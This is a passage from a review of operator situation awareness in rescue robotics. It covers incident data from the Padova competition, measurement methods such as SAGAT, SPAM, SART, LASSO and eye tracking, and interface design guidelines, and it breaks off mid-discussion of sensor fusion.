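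The coders' disagreements matter more, because the gap of three incidents between Team A and Team B could easily disappear under another pair of coders. Both coders found the same 71% of the 52 incidents. Of the remaining 15, one coder missed nine and the other missed six. Once both had noticed an incident, they almost always classified it the same way. For the 22 incidents that both found in eight independently coded runs, their kappa was 0.926, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The categories were therefore clear to the coders, but it was less clear when a bump became a critical incident. The coders settled their differences by discussion before they drew up the table.

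Team B's operator had by far the least information but the fewest incidents, while Team C had the most sensors and more than twice as many incidents as Team B. Scholtz and colleagues call Team B's low number of vehicle-state incidents "counter-intuitive". They note that Team B's robot was impressively mobile and suggest that the operator may have been able to judge its angle or instability from the downward-looking camera.

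Team B's camera plausibly explains some of the figures. It showed the space directly beside the robot, which an operator needs to see when squeezing the robot through a gap, and Team B had only one local-navigation incident. The researchers judged that Team C's all-round camera clearly did not help with local navigation, although it had been useful for finding the way in an earlier run. A view in every direction may still not show how close a wheel is to a brick. However, Team B had nine obstacle encounters to Team A's six. Team A's operator could point a camera at various angles while moving and could see behind the robot.

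The incident counts in the table cannot serve as a score for operators' awareness, because they also depend on how well each robot handles the terrain. Suppose two operators both fail to notice a ridge of rubble. One robot has better tracks and climbs over it, while the other tips on its side. Both operators had equally poor awareness, but only the second has an incident on record.

A team that explores more rubble also has more chances to get stuck, but the researchers did not divide the number of incidents by distance covered or by attempts at difficult obstacles. They noted some successes, such as passing through very narrow spaces, but coded only incidents with negative outcomes, so the table doesn't show how often each operator met a similar danger and got past it. Team C's total combines the incidents from its two robots, which had different controls and sensors.

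The coders attributed every incident to a lack of human-robot awareness, which is unsurprising because each team in the contest had one operator. Operators at the World Trade Center worked with cable handlers and task force members, so the contest result is not evidence that coordination between people causes few problems in a real search.

In the contest, the coders recorded no victim-identification incidents and no global-navigation incidents, such as driving out of bounds or searching the same area twice. The arenas were smaller than the standard test course, and the researchers warn that operators elsewhere will have more trouble keeping track of where they are. If a robot passes a victim and nobody notices, that might not count as a critical incident, because the robot harms nothing, but it was the most serious kind of error in the New York disaster.

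### Time spent regaining awareness

Missing awareness has done harm in some incidents, but operators also spend time maintaining awareness when nothing goes wrong. Yanco and Drury (2004) studied this use of time in *Where am I?* by combining usability testing with implicit and explicit measures of situation awareness. In usability testing, researchers observe the difficulties people have while doing typical tasks with a system.

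Operators spent an average of 30% of their time solely on acquiring or maintaining awareness. In a 20-minute search, that would be six minutes without progress towards a victim. Drury and colleagues later wrote that operators stop everything else to work out what is going on, even though the search is urgent. The total effort must be greater than 30%, because operators also learn from the changing picture while driving, and the 30% excludes that time.

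The percentage of a run spent looking around doesn't measure how well the operator understood the situation. An operator might spend 30% of a run looking around and understand the situation very well, or give up after 10% and drive on without understanding it. A designer could therefore reduce the percentage just by making operators careless. The percentage is useful alongside a check of what the operator knows, because a better interface should give the same or better understanding in less time.

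Driving the robot can also take an operator's attention away from the purpose of the search. After navigating for a while, a participant in the think-aloud study by Drury and colleagues said he had "sort of lost focus on what I'm supposed to be doing", which was to find victims.

Yanco and Drury found that operators were less aware of the space behind the robot than of the space in front or to the sides. In the New York rubble, robots were trapped by things just outside the camera's view. At Padova, Team A's operator used a rear camera to back out of spaces too tight to turn in, but he had to switch to it by hand, even when the robot was already reversing. Because three groups of operators with different robots had trouble with, or needed special help for, areas their main camera did not cover, this finding is easier to trust than any single count of incidents.

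The operators in Yanco and Drury's study did not use automatically generated maps to gain awareness, and each developed different strategies. The maps may have been inaccurate, hard to relate to the video, or unfamiliar. These explanations call for different remedies, and we can't tell which applies just from knowing that operators ignored the maps. The operator who drove through clear plastic at the 2002 competition had also missed a map that showed the obstruction.

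Operators also struggled to maintain awareness when the robot was in autonomous mode, an early sign of the out-of-the-loop problem in a rescue task. A person who gives each driving command knows what the robot is supposed to be doing, even if an obstacle stops it. When the robot chooses its own path, the operator has to work out what it is supposed to be doing as well as what it is actually doing.

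### Limits of the field evidence

These studies observed very few people. The analysis of the Miami drill covered five operators, and three operators made all 12 runs at Padova. Those runs are not independent observations, because an operator's habits and the robot's weaknesses carry over from one run to the next. If Team C's operator tended to cut corners, for example, he could have added incidents to all four of that team's runs. The count of 53 incidents is therefore weak evidence about rescue operators in general, though it is informative about those three teams.

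Every comparison involved several differences at once. Team B and Team C had different operators, vehicles, cameras and controls, so the totals cannot show which of these mattered. To find out whether a downward-looking camera prevents incidents, researchers would have to give operators the same robot and course, with and without that camera, and vary the order so that practice did not favour one condition. Scholtz and colleagues accept this and describe the competitions as a source of hypotheses about useful information, to be tested next in experiments. The display guidelines they drew from the 2003 contest are also hypotheses that need testing.

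Most of the operators were also driving by hand. The small robots at the World Trade Center had no interface for computer control, and the three teams at Padova and the operators in the Miami drill used teleoperation. Yanco and Drury's study did include an autonomous mode, and the robots in the later think-aloud study by Drury and colleagues had autonomous modes too. The difficulty Yanco and Drury found is a reason to study supervisory control separately, since an operator who no longer drives may miss different things.

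Later competitions let researchers observe robots with more autonomy. Boston Engineering (2022) describes research at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, where human operators remotely directed partly autonomous humanoid robots through standard tasks. The researchers observed both the robots on the field and the operators in the control room, so they could compare what an operator did with what was happening to the robot. They could enter only the control rooms of teams that had agreed to take part, so the sample was partly self-selected.

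Each setting also lacks something that another has. The searchers in New York worked in real danger and looked for real victims, but nobody could film the robots from outside. At Padova the researchers could film them, but the operators were in no physical danger and the victims were dummies. The competitors were also under time pressure and wanted to win, which may make people drive faster than they would near a trapped survivor. A drill is closer to a rescue team's work, though its operators know that nobody will die if they miss something.

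This evidence is best used to show that particular failures can happen. In one case, nobody on site noticed two sets of remains in a camera view, which proves that experienced searchers can overlook what a camera shows them. Such cases can't establish how often this happens, however many are collected. To measure that, researchers need to know everything there was to see and to ask operators what they have understood, without waiting for an accident to reveal it.

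## How operator awareness is measured

In 1988 Endsley published the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which measures how well operators understand a situation. A researcher stops a simulated task without warning, blanks the operator's displays and asks about the situation at that moment. The researcher then compares the answers with the simulator's record.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier systematic reviews, counts 38 tools for measuring situation awareness. Some rely on whether the operator answers questions correctly, and others on the operator's own opinion, an expert's judgement or bodily signals such as eye movements.

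### Freezing the task

SAGAT questions usually come from a goal-directed task analysis. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) describes how analysts interview people who know the job, list the operator's goals and the decisions each goal involves, and work out what the operator must perceive, understand and predict to make those decisions. If the goal is to bring a robot back safely, one decision is when to turn round. To decide, the operator needs to know the battery charge, whether it covers the return trip, and how much of it the next room will use.

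*Measuring Situation Awareness* describes how to run a session. Operators first practise with three to five training trials. The researcher waits at least three minutes before the first freeze and freezes the task at least twice per scenario, at random moments three to six minutes apart. The random timing keeps operators from memorising the screen just before a stop. During each freeze, which lasts no more than two minutes, operators answer about 10 to 15 questions with the displays hidden so that they can't look up the answers.

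SAGAT measures awareness at only a few moments, so it can miss an operator who loses track of the robot after one freeze and recovers before the next. It also covers only what the researchers thought to ask about. If no question covers the camera's direction, an operator who has forgotten that the camera points left can still get a perfect score.

### Two operators with the same score

In an invented example, two operators are tested separately as a robot searches a collapsed office. The researcher freezes the task at the same point for each operator and asks six questions. Researchers often mark each answer right or wrong, as in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), which compares augmented reality with a mobile interface.

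| Level | Question | Correct answer | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, perception | Where is the camera pointing, relative to the front of the robot? | 90 degrees left | Right | Wrong |
| 1, perception | What is the battery charge, to the nearest 10%? | 30% | Right | Right |
| 2, comprehension | Why has the robot stopped? | A cabinet is blocking its path | Right | Wrong |
| 2, comprehension | Is the charge enough to return to the entrance from here? | Yes | Right | Right |
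| 3, projection | Will it still be enough after the robot searches the next room? | No | Wrong | Right |
| 3, projection | Will the robot stay in radio contact to the end of the corridor? | No | Wrong | Right |
| | Total | | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Operator A understands the current situation but does not foresee that the robot will run out of charge and lose contact. A display of the robot's remaining range might help. Operator B has forgotten where the camera is pointing, sees clear floor in the picture and cannot explain why the robot has stopped. B needs an indicator of the camera's direction, and a range display would not help.

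The totals hide this difference, so researchers should report the results by question or by level. Even then, six answers are too few to judge any one operator. Both projection questions are yes-or-no, and someone guessing would get both right one time in four. More questions and more freezes would show whether B is good at projection.

Scholtz, Antonishek and Young (2004), in *Evaluation of a Human-Robot Interface*, adapted SAGAT to supervisors of robotic vehicles and outlined a method for evaluating a supervisory interface by assessing its user's awareness. Supervisors need different questions from drivers. They can safely ignore which way the wheels are turned, which a driver should know, but they should know whether the vehicle is following its plan and whether it is about to need help. Supervisors given a driver's questionnaire would lose marks for ignoring details that their job does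 not require.

### Asking questions while the task continues

In 1995, Francis Durso and colleagues introduced the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), an alternative that does not freeze the task. The researcher signals that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when the work allows. The displays stay visible while the operator answers. The researcher records whether the answer is right and how long it took. An operator who says within two seconds that the robot has enough charge to return probably knew already, or knew exactly where to look. One who takes ten seconds probably had to search for the gauge and work it out.

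Unlike SAGAT, SPAM therefore gives credit for knowing where to find information. This suits jobs in which operators sensibly leave details on the screen instead of memorising them. But a question about the battery can prompt an operator who had forgotten it to check the gauge and answer correctly. Operators also tend to accept questions in calm moments, so researchers learn least about the busiest moments, when awareness is likely to be worst. Endsley adds that SPAM scores correlate with workload, which makes slow answers harder to interpret.

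The human factors researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods raised a different objection to SAGAT in 1995. They argued that halting a simulation to question people may disturb the awareness the researcher wants to measure, and that the questions may serve as cues. For example, an operator asked about battery charge at the first freeze may watch the gauge for the rest of the session.

Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis of SAGAT and SPAM answers part of this objection. None of the 11 studies that checked whether SAGAT harmed performance or workload found that it did, while six of the 15 that used SPAM found some harm. Asking people questions while they work may therefore disrupt them more than pausing the task to ask. Endsley also found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, which weighs against the idea that a freeze mainly tests how well people remember a screen.

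These results do not show whether the questions act as cues, because a cue could improve awareness without harming performance. Cues could also distort a comparison between two interfaces. Suppose one interface displays the battery charge prominently and the other puts it in a corner. Once operators have learned from the questions at the first freeze to check the charge, the second interface will seem better than it is. Researchers can reduce the problem by drawing questions from a large pool, and can look for it by comparing answers at early and late freezes. Running some trials without freezes shows whether the freezes changed performance, but not whether they changed what operators knew.

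### Rating one's own awareness

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is much easier to use. After a trial, operators rate three things: how well they understood the situation (U), how much attention it demanded (D), and how much attention they had to give it (S, for supply). The researcher combines the ratings as

SA = U − (D − S).

The bracket is the shortfall in attention. If the situation demanded more attention than the operator could supply, the shortfall reduces the score.

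Suppose an operator drives a robot down a clear corridor and then over rubble, and rates both trials on scales from 1 to 7. Both times she rates her understanding 5 and her supply of attention 4, but she rates demand 2 in the corridor and 6 on the rubble. Her SART scores, calculated as understanding − (demand − supply), are 5 − (2 − 4) = 7 and 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. The score falls by four points although she reports understanding both situations equally well. Concentrating harder would raise it even if she learned nothing more. Green and colleagues report a common criticism that SART largely measures workload, and this arithmetic supports it.

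Another weakness of self-ratings is that people cannot rate what they don't know they have missed. An operator who has forgotten which way the camera is pointing may report excellent understanding. Ratings given after the trial also depend on memory, and operators who know the mission succeeded may remember understanding the situation better than they did.

In a 2020 meta-analysis, Endsley found that most studies comparing SART with SAGAT or SPAM reported no significant correlation, although some reported moderate ones. She argues that self-ratings such as SART reflect confidence and workload rather than awareness. In a single study that collected operators' true-or-false answers and their confidence in them, SART scores rose with confidence but fell as accuracy rose, which fits her interpretation.

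Confidence is still worth measuring, because operators who know they have lost track of the robot can act more cautiously. Asking for a confidence rating with each SAGAT answer lets researchers tell these operators from those who are confidently wrong, which neither SAGAT nor SART can do alone.

### Observers and performance

An expert can rate the operator instead. In the Situation Awareness Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scale (SABARS), developed for infantry platoon leaders, an observer scores behaviours that suggest good awareness. For a robot operator, these might include checking the rear camera before reversing. In a study of 14 infantry participants, SABARS ratings correlated with SAGAT scores.

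Observers don't interrupt the work, but they have to infer knowledge from behaviour. An operator who has failed to notice a hole looks the same as one who has noticed it and sees no need to act. Senaratne and colleagues warn in a 2025 interview study that this bias arises when observers have access only to the operator's actions and words. The researchers at the DARPA Robotics Challenge reduced the problem by placing observers both on the field and in the control rooms. Observers who have seen an operator succeed may also rate that operator's awareness generously, so a correlation between their ratings and performance is weaker evidence than it looks.

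Researchers sometimes use task performance to measure awareness. They might count how many victims an operator found in an arena, but that total, like the incident counts from Padova, also depends on the robot. A narrower test within the task is more informative. In their think-aloud study, Drury and colleagues gave participants 25 minutes to search and then five minutes to drive back to a place they had already seen, without having warned them that they would need to remember the way. Someone who sets off in the wrong direction probably lacks location awareness, but someone who runs out of time may know the way and be slow over rubble.

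### Coding what operators say

Drury and colleagues developed LASSO for the same study. The name stands for location, activities, surroundings, status and overall mission, the five kinds of awareness in their coding scheme. The method has four steps:

1. Participants think aloud while driving, and the researchers record them, their screens and the robot.
2. The researchers transcribe the recordings and divide them into utterances, each a block of statements on one topic.
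3. They code every utterance as positive, negative or neutral for each of the five kinds of awareness, checking it against the video and a map of the robot's path. Neutral means that the utterance does not bear on that kind.
4. They calculate percentages of utterances, because some runs ended early when a robot or battery failed.

One utterance can need several codes. If an operator remarks that the robot isn't moving but hasn't realised that an obstacle is blocking it, the remark gets a positive code for activities and a negative one for surroundings. Drury and colleagues found the coding much easier once they stopped trying to choose the single most relevant kind of awareness.

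With LASSO, researchers hear operators describe problems as they happen and can check whether those descriptions are accurate, which the speech analysis of the Miami drill did not allow. However, the method requires an outside view of the robot, and researchers still learn nothing about an operator who stays silent.

The percentages are also hard to interpret, because they depend on what prompts people to speak. The study compared an interface built around a map with one built around video. Positive remarks about location made up 15% of utterances with the map interface and 14.1% with the video interface, while negative ones made up 18% and 14.1%. The large map may simply have made participants talk about location more. Of the five kinds of awareness, only activities showed a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02), which is unsurprising with eight participants and 192 utterances.

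Two coders coded the same two runs and agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.68, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. They discussed their disagreements before coding the remaining runs.

### Awareness latency

Freezes and ratings say little about how quickly an operator notices a problem. Awareness latency is the delay between the moment a robot needs help and the moment the operator recognises it. An invented timeline shows how to compute it:

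| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:10 | The robot's track jams under a beam |
| 4:25 | A warning appears on the operator's screen |
| 4:52 | The operator looks at the warning |
| 5:05 | The operator says, "It's stuck" |
| 5:20 | The operator takes manual control |
| 5:50 | The robot is free |

The latency is 5:05 − 4:10 = 55 seconds. For the first 15 seconds the screen showed no warning, so a more attentive operator might not have done much better. A faster warning would shorten those 15 seconds, and a more noticeable one would shorten the 27 seconds before the operator looked.

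Researchers cannot directly observe when an operator recognises a problem, so they must choose a visible event to stand for it. The measured recognition time would be 42 seconds using the operator's first look, 70 using the moment the operator takes control, and 100 using the moment the robot is freed. The later times include time spent deciding and driving. An operator may also recognise a problem at once but finish something more urgent first, and a researcher who looked only at control inputs would mistake the delay for poor awareness.

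In a 2023 field experiment where one person remotely supervised robots on a smart farm, Senaratne, Pitt and colleagues measured two kinds of latency. Perceptual latency was the operator's delay in verifying fruit that a robot had detected. Comprehension latency was the delay in identifying that a robot was behaving inefficiently, which takes more than noticing a notification. The researchers examined how the task affected each kind and how each related to eye movements, according to *Our work presented and published at IEEE ROMAN conference* (2023), a summary by CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the study.

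Perceptual latency correlated strongly with how long the operator's eyes rested on things unrelated to the task. Comprehension latency correlated with the share of time the operator spent making rapid eye movements within the relevant parts of the screen. The study had only one participant, so these patterns may be one person's habits. It also covered only the periods around the delays, so it can't show whether the same eye movements occurred when nothing was wrong.

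### Following the operator's eyes

An eye tracker records where the eyes rest (fixations), how they jump between points (saccades) and how wide the pupils are. It runs continuously without interrupting the task, but a person can look at something without taking it in. The searchers at the World Trade Center watched the video repeatedly and still missed two sets of remains. Gaze is therefore mainly evidence about perception, and pupil size and fixations also change with workload and lighting. In one review, only four of the ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it found a significant correlation.

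*HRI-SA* (Senaratne, Attfield and colleagues, 2026) addressed the main limits of the farm study. Thirty people supervised simulated robots searching a tunnel and a cave for signs of casualties. The robots explored on their own, but participants had to drive them under low roofs and through narrow passages, and sometimes had to set new waypoints at junctions. Participants also checked the objects the robots detected. In the cave, they supervised two robots but saw camera images from only one, an arrangement meant to lengthen the delays.

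The researchers measured latency from the start of each need for help until its resolution. They then trained statistical models to judge, every five seconds throughout the mission, whether the operator was late in perceiving something. Using eye movements alone, the best result they highlight had a recall of 88.91%, meaning that the model caught about 89% of the intervals with a delay. Its F1 score was 67.63%. F1 combines recall, R, with precision, P, the share of alarms that are correct:

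F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Solving for precision gives about 55%, so nearly half of the alarms would be false. Adding simple information about the robots and the interface raised recall to 91.51% and F1 to 80.38%, which implies a precision of about 72%. Both precision figures are approximate, because the formula relating precision, recall and F1 may not hold exactly when results are averaged across test groups.

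A system that alerted operators this often without cause might distract them or lead them to ignore it. But the test was demanding, since it included the long stretches when the robots needed nothing. The researchers also tested the models on whole groups of data kept out of training. Some earlier studies let data from the same person appear in both training and testing, which can make a model look better than it would be with a new operator.

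### Whether awareness scores predict performance

If SAGAT measures something that matters, its scores should respond to changes that ought to affect awareness, and they should be related to performance. Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis supports the first expectation. SAGAT detected a difference that researchers had predicted in 85.5% of 152 studies, compared with 64% for SPAM. It did so in 94% of the 64 studies that followed her recommended procedure and had enough participants.

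These percentages are less conclusive than they look. A method that fails to find a predicted difference may be right, because the difference may not exist. Journals are also more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Endsley invented SAGAT, and the reviews supporting its validity are largely hers, although they cover more than 200 studies by many different researchers.

How well awareness predicts performance is more disputed. Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues warned in 2020 that Endsley's way of selecting statistically significant results could exaggerate the relationship. In a study of 20 people, a correlation has to be about 0.44 or more to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.25, most studies of that size would not produce a significant result, and the few that did would show correlations of at least 0.44. The average of only those results would be nearly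 double the true value.

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022) then did their own meta-analysis because of concerns that situation awareness may not capture the mental processes behind performance. According to Green and colleagues, it found that SAGAT and SPAM predict performance to similar extents, and that SART predicts it significantly but weakly. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance.

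A moderate correlation between awareness and performance fits Endsley's view that awareness makes good performance more likely without guaranteeing it, but this is a weak test of her theory because almost any positive correlation would fit. A stricter test would match each question to the decision that depends on it. For example, operators who correctly predict that the battery will not last should turn back in time more often than those who don't, while their answers about the camera should be less predictive of that decision.

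### Does "loss of situation awareness" explain anything?

Sidney Dekker, Erik Hollnagel and other safety researchers object that "loss of situation awareness" only renames the failure it is supposed to explain. If an investigator concludes that a robot fell into a hole because its operator lost situation awareness, but the only evidence for that loss is the fall, the explanation is circular. Dekker also warned in 2015 that investigators can use the phrase to blame people in hindsight, because they can always find something those people should have noticed.

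Measuring awareness before the outcome answers the objection that explanations based on awareness are circular because they infer poor awareness from the accident they are meant to explain. If the task is paused in minute seven and the operator says the floor ahead is solid when it has a hole, that answer is wrong whether or not the robot falls in minute nine. Poor awareness can also be ruled out as the explanation, since another operator may describe the hole correctly and still drive into it. This defence works for experiments, but not for an accident report written without an independent record of what the operator knew.

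Hindsight is harder to remove, because someone has to decide what the operator should have known. Setting that standard in advance helps, as it does with awareness violations, but experts may still disagree about what it should include.

Sarter and Woods made a broader criticism, calling situation awareness "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". Even if they are right, a label can be useful when researchers replace it with something specific. A designer can check and act on "the operator thought the camera faced forward, and nothing on the screen showed otherwise", but not on "the operator lost awareness".

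### Choosing a method for the setting

In a simulator, SAGAT is usually the best choice, because the researcher can freeze the task safely and the computer records the actual state of the simulation. Timing the operator's responses to planned events adds evidence about awareness between freezes. SPAM is a reasonable substitute when operators are supposed to look things up, provided that the study includes some trials without questions to check whether the questions disrupt the operators.

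Awareness is harder to measure in field trials because a robot on a slope may not be safe to leave and nothing records the whole scene automatically. Green and colleagues suggest adding an exercise of less than a day, with planned pauses for questions and a mission simple enough for the testers to know the correct answers. During the rest of the trial, researchers can film the robot and use LASSO to code what operators say. Green and colleagues also propose checking soldiers' routine reports of what they observe against the truth, though nobody has yet validated this as a measure of awareness. A rescue team could try the same with its reports of victims and blocked routes.

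Awareness is also difficult to measure in teams spread over several places. In *Situation awareness measurement*, Salmon reviewed the existing methods for use in military command and control and concluded that none was yet both valid and reliable in that setting.

In a live deployment, researchers should not freeze the task or distract the operator with questions. They can record control inputs, radio messages and perhaps gaze, and calculate awareness latency for events whose start the robot logs, such as a jammed track. They cannot calculate it for a victim nobody has found, because there is no record of when the victim came into view. Ratings collected afterwards can show how confident operators felt, but researchers would need an independent record to check whether that confidence was justified.

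## Design guidance for robot interfaces

Goal-directed task analysis, which gives researchers their SAGAT questions, can also give designers a specification for the operator's screen.

### From goals to information

Analysts start with the operator's goals, identify the decisions those goals require, and then identify the information needed for each decision. They break large goals into smaller ones, write each decision as a question, and ask other experts to check the resulting list.

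Analysts ask operators about their goals because the steps of a job depend on the equipment. If an operator says "I listen to the motors" because no display shows whether the robot is moving, the analyst records that the operator needs to know whether it is moving. Analysts also ask what operators would ideally like to know, including things their current robot has no sensor to measure.

Experienced operators of rescue robots are scarce, so designers may also need other sources to learn what operators should notice. In *Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems* (2002), Scholtz describes a project on remote supervision of a robotic vehicle in city traffic. To find out what the supervisor should notice, she used a driving tutorial whose instructor's manual identifies the hazards in each situation. She sorted the information into four groups: fixed surroundings,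 moving surroundings, the vehicle and the task. The information the supervisor needs changes from moment to moment, since a driver approaching a green light should look for different hazards from one approaching a red light.

In a hypothetical example of the analysis, a tracked rescue robot has looked into a gap under a fallen slab and is backing out when it stops making progress. The operator's goal is to get it out without damaging it, hurting a victim or bringing down more rubble.

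| Decision | Perceive (Level 1) | Understand (Level 2) | Predict (Level 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the robot really stuck? | Speed of the tracks, speed over the ground, age of the latest video frame | Whether the robot has stopped or the picture has frozen | Whether it will come free if it keeps reversing |
| What is holding it? | Tilt, motor current, how much track touches the ground, objects caught in the tracks | Whether the tracks are slipping, jammed or off the ground | Whether more power will free the robot or make things worse |
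| Which way should it move? | Obstacles and people on every side, direction of each camera | Which ways are open, and which pieces of rubble support the slab | Whether the move will tip the robot, hit someone or shift the slab |
| Should the operator keep trying? | Battery charge, damage so far | How much charge the robot can spare | Whether it could still reach the entrance after another attempt |

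To work out what is holding the robot, the operator has to combine several readings. If *u* is the speed of the tracks and *v* is the robot's speed over the ground, then

slip = 1 − *v*/*u*.

Suppose the operator commands the robot to reverse at 20 centimetres per second. If the tracks run at 20 and the robot moves at 18, the slip is 10%. The robot is reversing normally, so if the picture on the screen is still, the video has probably failed. If the tracks run at 20 and the robot doesn't move, the slip is 100%, and the tracks are spinning on loose ground or are off the ground. If the tracks don't turn but the motors draw a heavy current, slip is undefined and something has probably jammed the tracks. Extra power might dig spinning tracks in deeper or damage a jammed motor.

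A tracked robot needs a way to measure its speed over the ground without relying on its tracks, such as a laser range finder. The screen should also show the diagnosis, for example "tracks turning, robot not moving", so that the operator doesn't have to work it out from three gauges.

The analysis produces a list of needs but no layout, and how complete the list is depends on the experts. An expert who has never had a traction gauge may not think to ask for one. Designers therefore also need ways to check a finished interface, and guidance based on observed interface failures.

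### Questions for checking an interface

In a 2002 paper, Scholtz proposed six questions for evaluating how people work with intelligent systems. She and her colleagues later adapted them to rescue robots, merging two of the questions about interaction.

| Original question | Version for rescue robots |
|---|---|
| Is the information that the human needs to recognise that an intervention is necessary present? | Does the operator know enough about the robot's status and location to tell that it is working properly and avoiding obstacles? |
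| Is the information in an appropriate form? | Does the display limit what the operator has to remember and combine mentally? |
| Is the interaction language efficient for human and system? Do both handle interactions efficiently and effectively? | Are the controls efficient and effective for both, for example by giving the human shortcuts? |
| Does the design scale to more machines and interactions? | Can the operator direct more than one robot at once? |
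| Does the design allow for the machines to evolve? | Can designers add sensors and autonomy later? |

The questions about information come first because an operator has to notice a problem before intervening sensibly. Scholtz cites a study by Jones and Endsley in which 76% of pilots' awareness errors involved failing to perceive needed information. The proportion may differ for robot operators, who have less to see and hear than pilots do.

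Scholtz separates questions about information from questions about control because an interface can fail at one but not the other. One operator may know that a brick has jammed the left track but be unable to find the command that runs that track alone. Another may free the robot by luck without learning what held it. If a test recorded only whether the robot got free, evaluators would wrongly conclude that the first interface failed to inform its operator and that the second succeeded.

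She recommends SAGAT for the information questions and ordinary usability tests for the controls, with five to eight people from each class of user. The time for an interaction is the time the human takes to specify it plus the time the robot takes to carry it out. If an operator takes 12 seconds to set up a reversing manoeuvre and the robot takes 8 seconds to perform it, halving the set-up time cuts the total from 20 seconds to 14.

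### Guidelines from the rescue competitions

The five display guidelines that Scholtz and colleagues drew from the 2003 competition in Padova respond to particular kinds of trouble.

The first guideline is to give operators a frame of reference for the robot's position relative to its surroundings. Operators can judge a gap much more easily when the image includes the robot's wheels. For slopes, Scholtz and colleagues suggest a reference that shows steepness. An interface could do this by drawing an artificial horizon across the video, like the one in an aircraft.

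The second guideline is to show the robot's health and state, including which camera is active, where it points, how much grip the robot has, and how far it is tilting forwards or sideways. Some teams displayed battery life and sensor status, but the incidents involved robots that had tipped onto their sides, reared up or wedged parts of themselves under platforms, and a battery gauge doesn't help with those problems. The list includes the camera's direction because operators at other competitions had lost track of it.

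Third, the interface should combine data from different sensors. Operators can piece this information together themselves, for example by turning a camera to check a wheel, but this takes mental effort and they have to remember to do it. Scholtz and colleagues suggest linking the sonar to the cameras so that any obstacle the sonar detects automatically appears in the camera view.

The fourth guideline is to let the robot inspect its own body for damage and entangled objects. Some robots at Padova kept moving with debris caught in their mechanisms. The debris makes a robot effectively larger than its operator thinks, and it can hit a wall or a victim. For a robot that cannot move, Scholtz and colleagues propose showing how much of its tread or how many of its wheels touch the ground.

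The last guideline is that the interface should automatically show the information the operator needs in the current situation, such as a rear camera view when the robot backs up. An operator busy with a difficult manoeuvre may forget to switch cameras just when the view matters most.

Their advice to supplement video with other sensors applies to all five. If the screen relies on video alone, a bad radio link can hide the robot's position, state and surroundings from the operator all at once. Tilt and track speed can be sent as a few numbers, so a link too weak for video may still carry them. With those numbers, the operator of the robot under the slab could stop the motors before the video returns. But the numbers could not show whether a victim's hand was beside the track, so a robot that has lost its video should usually stay still.

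Drury and colleagues, working from two competitions, arranged their 2004 recommendations under four headings:

- More awareness: show a map of where the robot has been, and more information about the space immediately around it.
- Lower cognitive load: combine sensor readings so that the operator does not have to do so mentally.
- More efficiency: avoid multiple windows where possible, and support several robots within one.
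- Help in choosing the level of autonomy: assist the operator in judging how much the robot should do for itself at a given moment.

The first two headings overlap heavily with the five guidelines. The map of the robot's past route adds to the Padova guidelines, which deal mostly with the robot's present position and condition. An operator backing out of rubble can use the route to tell which way the robot came in. The fourth heading concerns the choice of mode, which an operator who drives everything by hand never has to make. A mode that keeps the robot clear of obstacles may prevent it from squeezing through the only way out, so the operator needs to know that the mode is responsible and that another is available.

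### Endsley's design principles

Endsley based her principles on a theory of how people build awareness and intended them for many kinds of system, whereas the rescue guidelines came from observing robots in difficulty. In *Designing for Situation Awareness* (2012), Endsley and Debra Jones advise designers to organise information around the operator's goals. For the robot under the slab, this would put tilt, track speed and the rear view together, even though they come from different hardware. They also recommend supporting comprehension by displaying what the data mean, as in "tracks turning, robot not moving", and supporting projection, for instance by drawing the path the robot will follow if it keeps reversing.

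Endsley and Jones advise keeping an overview of the whole situation visible at all times. The interface should support the current goal while letting important events catch the operator's attention. For example, an operator struggling with a track should still be able to see that the battery is nearly empty. Cues that identify a kind of situation should stand out, because they bring the right mental model to mind. The interface can also present information through more than one sense, for example by sounding a tone when the robot tilts too far.

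Another of their principles is to be careful about filtering out information. Hiding a normal battery reading reduces clutter, but the operator then cannot see how fast the charge is falling. When the reading reappears as a warning, the operator has to assess the battery without having seen the decline.

Endsley and Jones's principles for automation are more restrictive. Designers should automate only where necessary, preferring routine actions and leaving judgement to the operator. The automation should support the operator's awareness instead of just handing over a decision. It should have few modes, show clearly which one is active, and behave consistently across them. Endsley and Jones also warn against letting operators queue up long sequences of actions, because operators who do this have little reason to keep watching.

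An automatic "free the robot" button shows why these principles matter. It saves the operator time when it works, but if the robot rocks back and forth for a minute and stays stuck, the operator takes over a robot in a new position without knowing what was holding it. A design closer to the principles would identify the likely cause, propose a manoeuvre and show where the robot would end up, then let the operator start and stop the manoeuvre. That design is slower when the automation is right, so the better choice depends partly on how often the automation is wrong.

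Jennifer Riley, Endsley and other researchers at SA Technologies, a company that specialises in situation awareness, applied this approach to robots in a 2010 book chapter. Their model links the operator's awareness to decisions and actions, and to the task, the environment, the robot, the individual and team, and the interface. The model is a useful check on display guidelines because a better screen will not help much if the operator has not been trained on the robot or cannot hear the teammate handling its cable.

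### Where the guidelines conflict

Automatic view switching is meant to save the operator a step, but it can disorient them. A rear-facing camera shows an obstacle on the robot's left on the right side of the image, so an operator who doesn't notice the switch may steer into the obstacle while trying to avoid it. This is more likely when freeing a stuck robot, because the operator may rock it back and forth, and an interface that always matched the view to the direction of travel would switch at every reversal.

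A designer could show the rear view in an inset and leave the main picture alone, flip the rear image as a car mirror does, or switch to the rear view only after the robot has been reversing for a second or two. However, an inset is small, a flipped image makes signs unreadable, and a delay leaves the operator without the rear view when the robot starts to reverse. In every case, the screen should label the active camera, as the second guideline requires.

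Combining sensors can hide a faulty one. Suppose that a robot is backing towards a sheet of clear plastic. Its sonar detects the sheet at 20 centimetres, while its laser shines through the sheet and measures 180 centimetres to the wall behind. A common way to combine two readings, *x*₁ and *x*₂, is to weight each by its precision:

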